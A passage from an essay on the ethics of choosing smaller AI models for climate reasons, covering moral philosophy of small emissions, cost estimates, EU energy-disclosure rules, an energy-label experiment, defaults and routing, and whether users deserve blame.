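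But an act can be virtuous without being required, and Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong take this view of giving up the joyride. Tipping generously is a virtue, yet a customer who leaves an ordinary tip does nothing wrong. Virtues also show in how a person lives over months and years, so the model someone chooses for one email is almost no evidence of whether they are temperate. Someone who flies every month and carefully picks the small model for emails isn't temperate, and may be using an easy gesture to avoid thinking about the flights.

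It is also hard to say what counts as waste without asking how much is being used. Nobody calls a person wasteful for leaving three grains of rice on a plate. User A's saving on one email is nearly as trivial. A better example of intemperance would be a programmer who keeps ten agents running on the largest model overnight, mostly out of habit, and deletes the results in the morning without reading them.

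### If universities must not take part, what else must they give up?

de Fine Licht (2025), in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, examines whether universities should ban or heavily restrict students' use of AI for moral reasons, including its effect on the environment. Some of the arguments for a ban are about making a difference, and hold that a university's own decision adds to the harm. Others are about participation, and hold that a university should stay out of harmful practices whatever its own effect.

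De Fine Licht thinks the arguments about making a difference fail because companies train general models for everyone, so one university's ban wouldn't reduce training, and its effect on the climate would be "effectively zero". Students might also keep using AI in secret. The point about training is sound, but the effect of everyday use isn't quite zero. If 30,000 students each used AI as user A does, moving all of them to a small model would save about 21 tonnes of CO2e a year. At $190 a tonne, that is about $4,000 of damage. This is a small sum for a university, but it is enough to justify an hour of an administrator's time if the small model serves the students equally well.

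The participation arguments would also apply to a university's computers and servers, which contain materials whose extraction damages the environment and exploits workers. If taking part in such a system gives a university a strong reason for a ban, and it must act on every such reason, it would have to ban computers too. It could then do very little teaching or research. De Fine Licht treats this absurd result as a refutation of the arguments, a reductio ad absurdum. The paper recommends that universities teach responsible use, press companies for better standards and perhaps offset their emissions.

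De Fine Licht writes about a single university as an institution and sets aside arguments that students act wrongly. The charge of inconsistency also applies in part to individuals. Someone who must never take part in a harmful system can't buy a phone, and would struggle to buy shoes or vegetables. So anyone who holds that participation is always forbidden can't consistently apply this only to AI.

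The charge fails against the weaker view that participation gives people a reason they must weigh against what they would lose by abstaining. A university couldn't work without computers, but user A loses nothing by writing an email about a boiler without the large model. People who applied the weaker view consistently would choose the less harmful product whenever it was just as good and easy to find. That could become tiring, because there are so many products, but it isn't absurd.

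De Fine Licht thinks universities may have stricter duties than individuals because they could influence AI companies, which depend on them for future staff. A single subscriber has no such influence, and the choice of model is one of the few things about the service they control.

### The weighing principle

The philosopher Arthur Obst offers a way to get from reasons to duties that doesn't depend on any one of these accounts. Under his moral weighing principle, people are morally required to do something if they have a significant moral reason to do it and no sufficiently weighty moral reason against it. Someone who has a significant moral reason not to cause emissions, and no sufficient moral reason to cause them, must therefore refrain. "Required" here means only that the act isn't morally optional. The principle doesn't settle how serious a breach would be or whether anyone may blame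 the person for it.

Obst uses it to argue that some individual emissions are wrong:

1. The weighing principle is true.
2. There are significant moral reasons to reduce one's emissions, whether they come from expected harm, fairness, complicity or virtue.
3. People can make some reductions at trivial cost.
4. People are therefore morally required to make those reductions, unless they have a sufficient moral reason not to.

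This argument implies that it is wrong to take the Sunday drive or to leave a light on in an empty room. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that there may be a reason not to take the drive but deny that every such reason creates a requirement. They can point out that many people consider some acts praiseworthy but optional, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. For this reason, the philosopher Douglas Portmore rejects a principle that underlies Obst's. Obst can reply that losing a kidney is a serious sacrifice, which matters under the principle, while switching off a light is hardly a sacrifice at all.

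Obst also argues that anyone who praises people for cutting their emissions must think the reasons for doing so are significant, since it would be silly to praise someone for acting on trivial reasons. This is a good argument about someone who gives up flying, but it would be odd to praise someone for using a small model to write one email, which suggests that the reason in that case is trivial.

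Whether user A's reason is significant depends on what "significant" refers to. If it refers to the size of the problem, every gram of emissions is significant because climate change is, including the emissions from making a cup of tea. If it refers to the person's own contribution, one email is far too small to be significant, and a year's questions are probably too small as well. Obst mentions an estimate that American Christmas lights use more electricity than El Salvador. This shows that small uses can add up in a big country, but not that one string of lights is a serious moral matter.

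In Cullity's human chain, a person's participation can matter even if their individual contribution doesn't. Accounts based on participation might therefore make user A's reason significant despite its small size, but most of them require a joint effort or a shared plan, and user A's choice of model is part of neither. The best conclusion is that user A has a slight moral reason to choose the small model, too slight to be a duty under the weighing principle. User C's reason is significant, because C could save 180 to 540 kg a year.

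A more general version covers all reasons, not only moral ones, and leaves out the word "significant". It holds that a person who has any reason to do something, and no sufficient reason against it, is irrational not to do it. Even user A should then choose the small model if there is no reason at all to use the large one, though in practice there nearly always is.

### What restraint costs

A user who chooses the small model may lose time and accuracy. The philosopher Judith Lichtenberg points out that it also takes effort to find out which choice does less harm and to remember to make it. Obst accepts that this effort counts, but denies that it excuses pointless emissions that people already know are harmful. For chatbots, the emissions at stake are so small that this effort can be a large part of the total burden.

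The table shows how much time a user could lose by choosing the small model before that time is worth more than the climate damage avoided. As before, user A's time is worth $20 an hour and user C's is worth $60. The two higher prices are Kron's and the one calculated with every climate death valued at $10 million.

| Choice | At $190 a tonne | At $2,300 a tonne | At $27,000 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
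| User A, one email | 0.003 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| User A, a year of questions | 24 seconds | 5 minutes | 57 minutes |
| User C, one working day | 8–25 seconds | 2–5 minutes | 19–58 minutes |

Someone who thinks harm to others should count ten times as much as inconvenience to the user can multiply every figure by ten. Even then, the emissions from a single email, valued at $190 a tonne, would justify only a thirtieth of a second of inconvenience.

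When the small model does equally well, the only drawback of choosing it is the effort of switching. Switching models in a menu takes a few seconds, which is too long to be worthwhile for one email even at the highest price in the table. Changing the setting permanently takes the same few seconds but saves a whole year's emissions, which makes it worthwhile at every price. User A has a slight reason to use the small model by default, but no reason to think about the climate before each email. User C has a duty under the weighing principle. If the small model can rename a variable across fifty files as reliably as the large one, and C can send such jobs to it automatically, C has no sufficient reason to use the large one.

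If the large model is slightly better, the choice depends on whether the difference matters for the task. A more elegant email asking for a boiler repair won't get the boiler repaired sooner, so elegance is hardly a reason to use the large model for it. But if the better draft saves user A ten seconds of editing, that benefit far outweighs the harm from the extra emissions. User C needs a larger benefit. Slightly tidier code that nobody will read again doesn't justify the extra emissions, but code that saves C a minute a day does, at least if the harm is valued at $190 a tonne.

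The answer changes again when an error would be costly. Suppose a parent asks whether two medicines are safe to give a child together. Assume that the small model gives one more wrong answer in every thousand, and that one in a hundred of those leads to harm as bad as losing $10,000. The expected cost of using the small model is

0.001 × 0.01 × $10,000 = 10 cents.

A long reasoned answer from a large model uses about 3.9 Wh and causes less than 0.03 cents of climate damage at $190 a tonne. The numbers for errors are invented, but the large model would still be the better choice if they were a hundred times too high. Because the child's safety is a weighty moral reason, the weighing principle may even require the parent to use the more accurate model, which isn't always the larger one. The parent should also ask a pharmacist, whichever model they use.

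Users often can't tell in advance whether the small model will be good enough. Trying it first and moving to the large one if it fails can save energy, but reading a bad draft takes time. Half a minute of user A's time is worth more than a year's climate saving at $190 a tonne, so user A should go straight to the large model for anything the small one might well get wrong.

Trying the small model first suits user C better when software can check the result, because C loses little time if automatic tests catch a failed attempt and pass the job to a larger model. If the small model makes subtle mistakes that C finds only a week later, starting with it wastes more than it saves. Uncertainty about which jobs belong in which group is a good excuse at first, but it becomes a poor one after a month of work, when C will know much better.

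People easily exaggerate the reasons for doing what they already want to do, and Obst treats an excuse that never changes with the circumstances as a warning sign. A programmer may well be right that a live payment system is too important for the small model, but one who says the same about every job, including fixing a typo in a comment, is probably making excuses.

### Giving money instead

User C might prefer to keep the large model and pay someone else to cut emissions. De Fine Licht suggests that universities could do this by offsetting, which means paying for projects such as tree planting or wind farms. Placani accepts that offsets can fulfil the duty not to harm if they work, but doubts that they currently do. Some projects would have gone ahead without the money, and forests can burn down.

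In 2015 Cullity cited a price of $550 for offsetting 25 tonnes, or $22 a tonne. At that price, offsetting the extra emissions from a year of using the large model instead of the small one would cost user A about 1.5 cents and user C $4 to $12. Reliable offsets may cost much more now, but if only a tenth of the claimed cuts were real, C could buy ten times as many for $40 to $120 a year. If the large model saves C even five minutes a week, keeping it and buying the offsets is better for both C and the climate than switching to the small one.

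A donation offsets the use of a large model only if the user would not have made it otherwise. Someone who would give $100 a year to climate projects whichever model they used has not offset their use of the large one. Donating also doesn't justify wasting electricity, because a user who loses nothing by choosing the small model can do so and still give the money.

Whether a donation cancels a reason against waste depends on where the reason comes from. If it comes from expected harm, a large enough donation to an effective project cancels it. Such a donation also cancels a reason based on doing a fair share to cut the world's emissions, since paying for a cut is a way of contributing. But the programmer who broke the team's agreement has still been unfair to the other nineteen, unless they agree to accept money instead. If it is wrong to support a reckless company, donating to a wind farm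 doesn't end the support. And someone who leaves ten agents running for no purpose is still wasteful after paying to offset the emissions, though less harmful.

Cullity raises a further difficulty for people who offset because of expected harm. If a few dollars can protect others from a person's own emissions, a few more can protect them from someone else's, and it is hard to say why the person should stop at their own. People may have less reason to prevent harm that others cause than to avoid causing it themselves, but they still have some reason. At $22 a tonne, a $25 gift from either user A or user C would avoid more emissions than user C could save in a year by giving up the large model, even if only half of the claimed cuts were real.

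## What users know and how labels and defaults change their choice

A user who wants to choose the small model for environmental reasons has to know which model uses less energy. Chatbot menus show tier names and developers' websites show prices, but neither lists energy use in watt-hours.

### What a user can look up

Energy ratings exist for open models, which anyone can download. *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* describes Hugging Face's public leaderboard, which compares models on the same tasks. Hugging Face measures only the energy used by the graphics chips, mainly Nvidia's H100, and updates the results about every six months. Clark (2025) reports in *How much energy does AI actually consume?* that some models on the leaderboard use over 100 times as much energy as others in the same class. The ML.ENERGY researchers added reasoning models and Nvidia's newer B200 chip to their own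 leaderboard in February (*Release*, 2026).

These ratings depend heavily on test conditions. In December 2025 the AI Energy Score team found that reasoning models used 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning or with it turned off, according to Fortune (2025). In Yang and Armour's tests, which capped the length of answers, the average increase was 3.7 times. Reasoning used much more energy in both cases, but users can't predict from either figure how much it will use on a particular company's servers.

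People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can't look up their model on these leaderboards. Sasha Luccioni, who leads AI Energy Score, told Clark in 2025 that companies with closed models had not submitted them for testing. Users can't get a reliable figure by asking the chatbot either. It normally has no access to the server's electricity meter, so its answer is a guess based on its training text or a web search. ChatGPT gave Clark a range of 0.1 to 1 Wh per query, and Grok gave an estimate of 0.02 to 0.05 Wh for its own.

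Users who know nothing about the model can still save energy by asking for shorter answers. Clark describes tests at University College London in which halving a 400-word answer cut energy use by 54 percent, while halving a 400-word prompt cut it by only 5 percent.

### What the law makes companies disclose

The most relevant law is the EU AI Act. Annex XI requires companies that develop general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If they don't know it, they may estimate it from the computing resources used. They have to give this documentation to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish it.

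Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The table shows who can get the most relevant details under that form.

| Information | EU's AI Office | National regulators | Companies building on the model | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Figure, on request | Range, on request | Range | Nothing |
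| Energy used in training | On request | On request | Nothing | Nothing |
| Computation for a sample task | On request | On request | Nothing | Nothing |

The form has a field for the computation behind a sample task, but none for the energy an answer takes. Each company chooses the task and the hardware, so the figures may not be comparable. The size ranges aren't much help to companies that build on the models, because the top one, "more than a trillion parameters", would cover both Kimi K3 and a model ten times as large. The form also has no field for active parameters.

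Companies may also enter "N/A" for training energy if a hardware or computing supplier hasn't given them the information they need to estimate it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argues that this exemption breaks the law and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission replied that it could judge the code only as a whole. In February 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to address the complaint (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

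Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand the documents and fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). So far it has mostly relied on talks with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* gives August 2027 as the deadline for companies to document models they released before August 2025. Separate EU rules make data centres report their energy use, but users can't tell from a building's total which model to pick.

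A label for users is still only a possibility. In April and May 2026, the Commission consulted developers on how to measure the energy AI models use in training and everyday operation. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* says the results will support the design of a possible energy and emissions label. But the AI Act gives the Commission no legal basis for such a label, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*. Detailed standards for documenting energy efficiency don't exist yet either, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

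### An experiment with an energy label

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, tested whether a label would change people's choices. They recruited British workers online, paid each £1 and analysed results from 365 of them. Each participant chose one of two AI models and used it to plan a week's holiday for two on a £2,000 budget. Sessions averaged about ten minutes.

Klesel and Messer had participants choose between two AI models, both with the invented name Gregale. One had five out of five stars for performance and the other had three. A randomly chosen group of 192 participants saw only the stars. The other 173 also saw an energy grade from A to G, like the one on European household appliances. The five-star model had an F and the three-star model a B. Participants didn't know that, whichever model they chose, their answers came from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI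 model.

| | No energy label | Energy label |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 192 | 173 |
| Chose the three-star model | 9 (4.7%) | 68 (39.3%) |
| Chose the five-star model | 183 (95.3%) | 105 (60.7%) |

The label made people about eight times as likely to choose the efficient model. Klesel and Messer report that the odds rose more than twelvefold, which is the same result expressed differently. Odds compare the people who chose the efficient model with those who didn't, so they rise faster than the share does. (The main test statistic in the paper doesn't fit these counts, but recalculating it still gives a difference far too large to be chance.)

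The label had a stronger effect on people who said they felt responsible for saving energy and resources. Among participants who saw only the stars, these attitudes made no detectable difference, which is understandable because the stars gave no information about energy. But only nine people in that group chose the three-star model, too few to learn much about the kind of person who chose it.

### Why the greener choice pleased people less

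Among the participants who saw the label, those who chose the efficient model were less satisfied afterwards than those who chose the five-star model, with median scores of 5.33 and 6.00 out of 7. They also rated its answers as less accurate and reliable, with a median of 5.00 compared with 5.33. Both options used the same underlying model, so its quality can't explain these differences.

Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people who expect worse answers judge the ones they get more harshly. That is plausible, but participants chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed from the start. People who care about energy might judge AI more harshly in general. A better test would randomly tell some people they were using the efficient model and others they were using the powerful one, and compare their ratings.

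If the placebo effect is real, users of a small model could be slightly less happy with it even when it writes equally good emails, and they could misjudge how much quality they are giving up. A blind comparison avoids this problem. On compar:IA, a French government website, people judge answers without knowing which models wrote them, and compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* ranks the models by these votes.

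Klesel and Messer also looked for moral licensing, in which people who have done one good thing feel free to behave worse afterwards. Someone who had picked the efficient model might then use it more. People who chose the efficient model sent a median of 4.5 prompts, compared with 4 for the other model, and the average length of the exchanges was almost the same. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the tests were very weak. They would have detected real differences this small only about 5 percent of the time for prompts and about 12 percent for length.

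The experiment therefore can't rule out slightly heavier use after a green choice, but it makes the tenfold increase that would cancel the saving very unlikely, at least within one session. Over months, users might come to use a model more heavily if they think of it as green.

### Would a real label work as well?

The label would probably have less effect outside the experiment. Participants had to spend 30 seconds on the page showing the two models before choosing, which gave them time to notice the label. Someone opening a chatbot to write an email may not look at the menu at all. Participants were also planning an imaginary holiday, so they lost nothing if the plan was bad. Someone asking about a medicine or a tax bill might well ignore the grade.

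The gap in quality was also artificial. Klesel and Messer point out that light bulbs are simpler to label, because an 11-watt LED gives as much light as a 75-watt incandescent bulb. AI models differ in quality as well as energy use, and most users can't tell how much worse a small model will be at their task. The experiment reduced this uncertainty to two stars, so it can't show how many people would choose an efficient model that seemed almost as good as the alternative, or keep using it after a few bad answers.

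A letter grade also doesn't show how much energy a switch would save. For user A, who asks 20 ordinary questions a day, moving from an F model to a B model might save 0.7 kg of CO2e a year. For user C, who runs coding agents all day, the same switch could save several hundred kilograms. A label that gave grams of CO2e per task or kilowatt-hours per year would be more useful to both, though user A might reasonably ignore it. Klesel and Messer suggest testing labels that give emissions in grams.

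An energy label for a chatbot would have to account for the reasoning setting as well as the model. If it graded only the model, a small model could keep a good grade even when long reasoning made it use more energy than a large model that answers at once. A figure that updated with the user's settings would avoid this, but only the company running the model could supply it accurately.

### Showing people their own use

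In *GPTFootprint*, researchers at Princeton built a browser extension that added a panel to ChatGPT. The panel showed the user's energy use as hours of running a light bulb and their water use as cups, along with a score out of 100 that fell with each question. After every seven questions, a pop-up told users how much they had used.

Nine students tried the extension for a week. They said they had learned a lot, and their average concern about the impact of their questions rose from 3.0 to about 3.6 out of 5. But together they asked 134 questions that week, 19 percent more than the 113 they asked in a week before the trial. Four students asked fewer questions, four asked more and one asked the same number.

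The increase doesn't show that the panel made people use ChatGPT more. One student, who had writing to do, went from one question to 16, and without that student the increase is only 5 percent. The trial also had no comparison group. Still, the trial suggests that awareness has little effect when people need the help. Some students said that ChatGPT was too useful to give up or that their own share of its impact was small.

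The panel also overstated the students' energy use about tenfold, counting 2.9 Wh for each question when the current estimate for a short answer is about 0.3 Wh. At the lower figure, all 134 questions used about 40 Wh, roughly as much as one 50-step task for a coding agent. If the students mostly kept going despite the inflated figures, accurate ones would probably have discouraged them even less.

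### Asking less, and starting a new chat

Digital sobriety means using software only when it is needed. Jennings, Deb and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Sustainable AI Assistance Through Digital Sobriety*, applied this idea to questions people ask chatbots about software. They randomly drew 200 conversations with software-related questions from a set of a million chatbot conversations that other researchers had published in 2023. They removed duplicates and unusable prompts, then sorted the remaining 148 by hand.

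Jennings and colleagues judged 64 of the 148 requests, or 43 percent, to be unnecessary, because an ordinary web search or existing documentation could have answered them. One example was a question about how merge sort, a standard sorting method, works. Another 61 needed more complex reasoning, such as comparing options or summarising a text. The other 23 were for convenience, such as rewriting a standard function with new names, and the researchers left open whether these needed AI.

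The 43 percent is probably too high because the sample included only prompts in which a sentence or clause began with a word such as "how", "what" or "explain", which favours factual questions over requests to write or fix code. The conversations also come from 2023, before coding agents were common, so they are weak evidence about user C.

Jennings and colleagues estimate that avoiding unnecessary questions could cut energy use by up to 43 percent, but no user in the study changed their behaviour. The estimate assumes that every question uses the same energy, although factual questions often have short answers, which use less. It also assumes that a search uses 0.03 Wh, a tenth of their figure for an AI answer. They cite a 2009 Google post for this, but Google's figure that year was 0.3 Wh, which would leave no saving. Even if 0.03 Wh is right for a search today, a small model uses about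 the same, so users could save about as much energy by asking one as by searching the web.

*Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2025) recommends starting a new chat whenever the topic changes. A basic chatbot sends the model the whole conversation with each new message, so asking about a recipe after a long discussion of tax law makes the model process that discussion again.

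The researchers tested the idea on a month of records from an organisation's internal chatbot, covering about 40,000 conversations. The records didn't include the message text, so they assumed that a long pause meant a new topic and calculated how many input tokens starting a new conversation at that point would have saved.

| Start a new chat after a pause of | Conversations affected | Reduction in input tokens |
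|---|---|---|
| More than 24 hours | 372 | 2.2% |
| 30 minutes or more | 5,073 | 19.1% |

The energy saving would be smaller than 19 percent, because reading a token takes less energy than writing one and fresh starts don't shorten the answers. Some people also return to the same topic after lunch and would have to explain it again. Ruf and Detyniecki estimate that the organisation would have saved between 25 and 69 kg of CO2e that month. Their estimate seems far too high for a current service, because at 0.3 Wh a message and the average American carbon intensity, all 144,000 messages would cause only about 15 kg.

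The advice is still sensible, because following it takes one click and loses nothing when the old text is irrelevant. It may matter more for user C, whose agents read far more text than they write. Servers can store that text between calls, which reduces the saving, but may have to process it again after a long break.

### What a default can do

Unlike all these measures, a default works even if users do nothing. Klesel and Messer suggest making the small model the default and letting people switch to the large one. They didn't test this, but they call defaults one of the most effective ways to influence a choice.

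The table compares a label with a default for a million people who use a chatbot as user A does. It assumes that the label works as well as it did in the experiment and that 80 percent of people, a figure chosen only for illustration, keep the small model when it is the default.

| Menu | Share using the small model | CO2e avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| No energy label | 4.7% | None (starting point) |
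| Energy label | 39.3% | 240 tonnes |
| Small model as default | 80% | 520 tonnes |

One person who switches saves 0.0007 tonnes a year, so a company that changes its default could save about as much as 750,000 people switching on their own. On these assumptions, the default saves more than the label as long as more than 39 percent of people keep it. But even with a billion such users, the default would save only about 520,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a thousandth of a percent of the world's CO2 emissions.

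Defaults for agents can save much more per person. If an employer made the small model the default for a thousand programmers like user C, and all of them kept it and got the same work done, the switch would save 180 to 540 tonnes a year. That is about as much as a label or a default would save among a million casual users. The employer could also measure whether the work got worse, which would be hard for individual programmers.

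### When software picks the model

With automatic routing, software chooses a model for each request, and the user may never know which one replied. One kind of router estimates how hard the request is and sends it to the smallest model likely to handle it well. Another sends the request to a small model first, checks the answer and passes the request to a larger model if the answer isn't good enough.

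Suppose a router sends 80 percent of ordinary questions to a small model and the rest to a large one. If a tenth of the small model's answers fail and the large model has to redo them, the average energy per question is

(0.8 × 0.03) + (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.108 Wh.

That is 64 percent less energy than sending everything to the large model would use, not counting the router's own energy. The saving is within the range Saad-Falcon and colleagues found in their simulation. If half of the small model's answers failed, it would fall to 32 percent.

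A router can also increase energy use. Suppose it sends 90 percent of questions to the small model but has the large one reason at length about the other 10 percent, at 3.9 Wh each. The average is then 0.42 Wh per question, more than if the large model had answered every question briefly. A company that designs its router to give the best answers could easily increase energy use this way, especially if the router often classifies simple questions as hard.

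Companies have a reason to avoid waste, because requests that use less chip time cost them less to serve. But they also compete on quality, and users are more likely to complain about a bad answer than about an unnecessarily thorough one. Without energy figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company's router saves energy overall.

Routing also takes some of the choice away from users. Klesel and Messer object that it does nothing to make people aware of energy use, and suggest letting users override it. Routing suits user A, who then doesn't have to think about 0.27 Wh each time they write an email. User C needs more control, because the router may pick too weak a model for a difficult change.

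## Whether users can be blamed

People can do wrong without deserving blame. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle has done something terrible, but isn't at fault. So even if user C, the programmer who runs coding agents all day, ought to use a small model for routine jobs, C might not deserve blame for using a large one.

### What blame requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes blame as a response to someone's wrong or bad acts, attitudes or character. Philosophers disagree about what the response is. Some think it is a judgment that the person has shown ill will, while others think it is an emotion such as resentment, or a form of protest. They agree more about when someone is blameworthy, which usually takes three things:

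- The person did something wrong or showed an objectionable attitude.
- They knew what they were doing, or should have known.
- They had enough control to act differently.

Blaming users can still be a mistake. The blamer needs good evidence, a sense of proportion and the standing to blame, meaning that it is the blamer's place to do it. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out that someone can be blameworthy even if blaming them would backfire or be hypocritical.

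User A, who asks a chatbot 20 ordinary questions a day, doesn't meet the first condition. Under the weighing principle, A's reason to choose the small model is too weak to amount to a duty, so using the large one isn't wrong.

An attitude can be objectionable even when the act does almost no harm. Suppose someone believes that each AI-written email takes half a litre of water from a town in a drought, and uses the large model anyway because the town is far away. The belief is false for an ordinary answer today, but the person's indifference to the town is real and could deserve blame. Most people who choose the first model on a menu have no such attitude.

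Ignorance usually excuses people unless they are at fault for being ignorant. User A can't look up the energy use of ChatGPT's models, and it would be unreasonable to expect A to try very hard. If A's time is worth $20 an hour, an hour of research costs as much as the climate damage at stake over 150 years. User C can't look up watt-hours either, but C's bill shows tokens and prices, and C can test which jobs the small model handles. If C never checks because the answer might be inconvenient, C's ignorance is a poor excuse.

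Users differ more in how much control they have than in how much they know. Those on a free plan or with a strict employer may have no choice of model, while others choose one for every job. Pressure also reduces control, to varying degrees. A programmer who must fix a payment system before midnight has less chance to try the small model first than one with a free afternoon.

A critic also needs evidence. A colleague who sees C using the large model doesn't know whether the small one already failed at the same job. Even if C is wasting electricity, the blame should be proportionate. A remark over lunch might be fair, but refusing to work with C would not.

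Standing is the most disputed condition. Suppose the colleague flies often. User A would have to choose the small model for about 1,400 years to avoid as much warming as one flight that emits a tonne of CO2e causes. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that hypocritical blame is unfair because hypocrites give their own interest in escaping blame more weight than the other person's. Other philosophers doubt that people may dismiss a criticism because it comes from a hypocrite. Their doubt seems right when the criticism is true, because the colleague's flights don't reduce the electricity C's agents use.

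People can also lack standing to blame users because the matter is none of their business or because they are complicit. Emissions affect everyone, so the choice of model isn't private in the way a family quarrel is. Complicity is a bigger problem for AI companies. A company that makes its large model the default and publishes no energy figures is badly placed to criticise customers for using that model.

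### Blame, guilt and criticism of a practice

Guilt is blame that people direct at themselves, and it is appropriate only if they have done something wrong. Wickham, whose coding agents used nearly $6,000 of tokens in about six months, asks how guilty to feel. The answer depends on how much of that use was wasteful, which can't be determined from the total emissions. Some guilt would be reasonable if much of it was, but if most of the work needed a large model, Wickham could regret the emissions and perhaps offset them without feeling guilty.

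Criticising a practice doesn't require anyone to be at fault. If a team leader discovers that a template written two years ago sends every job to the largest model, the leader can call this wasteful and change the template without blaming anyone.

Nearly every philosopher who writes about the knowledge condition treats praise and blame as responses to what someone has done, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*. On the rival, forward-looking view, people should blame others when doing so has good results. Blaming AI users would then be justified only if it changed their behaviour, and there is little evidence that it does. In the GPTFootprint trial, several students felt guilty about their ChatGPT use, but the group's use didn't fall.

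Most evidence about how people judge AI users on environmental grounds is anecdotal. Matthew Roling, who directs a climate programme at Northwestern University's business school, says in Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025) that people are often surprised to hear that a "climate person" uses AI. Masley has met people whose organisations refused to buy chatbot access because they worried about the impact of individual prompts. In surveys, nearly half of American workers say they hide their use of AI to avoid judgment, but much of that judgment may be about laziness or cheating.

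### The case against blaming users

Innes, who works on digital sustainability for British colleges and universities, contrasts two camps in the August 2026 essay. The "don't panic" camp includes Masley and the writer Benjamin Todd. The "be more responsible" camp compares careful use of AI to recycling or switching off lights. Innes accepts the first camp's arithmetic but also estimates the total energy use. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts would use about 600 megawatt-hours a day.

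Over a year that is about 0.2 terawatt-hours, or 0.14 percent of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Innes also writes of a couple of billion people sending a hundred or so prompts a day, which would be 80 times as many prompts as in the essay's figures, which work out to about three a day for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. Ordinary text chat therefore uses a noticeable amount of electricity in total, but that doesn't make each person's small share a serious wrong.

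A year earlier, *Academics should not feel guilty about AI use's environmental impact* (Innes, 2025) argued that blaming individuals "misses the point entirely". Innes calls moving responsibility from companies to their customers "green shifting". Many academics use AI because they have too much work, and Innes thinks it unfair to single them out while nobody questions video calls or streaming. But Innes welcomes awareness of the impact, because it helps people make informed choices and press institutions to change. One reader replied that academics have responsibilities to the environment too. Innes could accept that, since people can have a responsibility without having failed to meet it.

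Roling also thinks the burden should fall on companies and regulators, and says that eating two fewer hamburgers a year would make up for sporadic AI use. Roling uses a figure of 5 grams of carbon dioxide per query, roughly fifty times the 0.1 grams calculated earlier for a short answer. The lower figure strengthens the case for not blaming casual users, because one hamburger, with emissions of 2 to 3 kilograms, causes as much warming as about three years of user A's questions. But user C could cut emissions by 180 to 540 kilograms a year, as much as by skipping 60 to 270 hamburgers.

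In *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*, Gilbert (2025) sees little sense in discouraging people from using chatbots for environmental reasons, and would rather they insulated their homes. Gilbert wants AI companies to disclose their energy and water use, and estimates that individuals' use of language models may be as little as 3 percent of AI use. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that most of AI's climate impact will come from consumer tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot.

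These claims may conflict less than they seem to. Gilbert describes individuals' use of language models in 2025, while Joshi describes future impacts from products that also make images and work inside office software. Even if Joshi is right about the total, we can infer little from it about whether users are to blame, because companies add AI to products whether or not customers ask for it. Someone who gets an AI summary above their search results hasn't chosen any model.

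The most developed argument comes from Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), who make two main objections to moralising individual use in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*. First, it is unfair to rely on users' self-restraint when companies design products to encourage more use, for example by having the chatbot suggest follow-up questions. Second, moral criticism of individuals draws attention away from politics. They cite the philosopher Matej Cíbik's example of campaigns against slavery, which achieved more by demanding abolition than by asking owners to free their slaves, because the demand for abolition directed attention to the law instead of individual owners.

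Maitra and colleagues value restraint when people choose it, but don't think society should expect it of them. They don't excuse misuse or deny that users have any responsibility. The second objection is also about the effects of blame, so it leaves open whether some users deserve it. User C could deserve blame for wasting electricity even if public campaigns against people like C would do more harm than good.

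Maitra and colleagues' suspicion of carbon labels seems less justified. They treat labels as a way of making users responsible, but they also want companies to measure and publish energy use, which labels would force companies to do. Employers and regulators could use the same figures, even if user A ignored them.

Mühlhoff (2025), in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, would go further and change the subject of AI ethics to who profits from the technology, who suffers from it and how governments should control it. On this view, the important moral work happens in political movements that take responsibility together, and "not in the moral behaviour of the individual agent".

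But Mühlhoff also says that the shared habits of users make most AI possible, and warns that people who do harm shouldn't be absolved just because each one's contribution is marginal. The manifesto is therefore hard to use as an excuse for user C. It supports judging C's habits as part of a wider pattern, along with the companies and employers that encourage them.

### BP and the carbon footprint

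Critics of individual blame often point to the history of the carbon footprint. The ecologist William Rees coined the term "ecological footprint" in the early 1990s. The oil company BP then popularised "carbon footprint" in a campaign from 2004 to 2006, spending over $100 million a year to present itself as "Beyond Petroleum", as the historian of science Geoffrey Supran explains in WBUR's *How Big Oil helped push the idea of a carbon footprint* (2023). According to OpenMind's *Deconstructing the carbon footprint*, the advertising firm Ogilvy & Mather had pitched a personal carbon calculator to BP. *The carbon footprint sham* reports that 278,000 people used it in 2004 alone.

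BP's 2006 advertisement *Your carbon footprint* described a carbon footprint as the carbon dioxide from daily activities, "from mowing your lawn to vacuuming your home". It invited readers to reduce theirs and to see how BP was reducing its own. DW's *Should I feel guilty about my carbon footprint?* argues that the campaign shifted responsibility from BP to the public for the damage its products did, while the company went on extracting oil.

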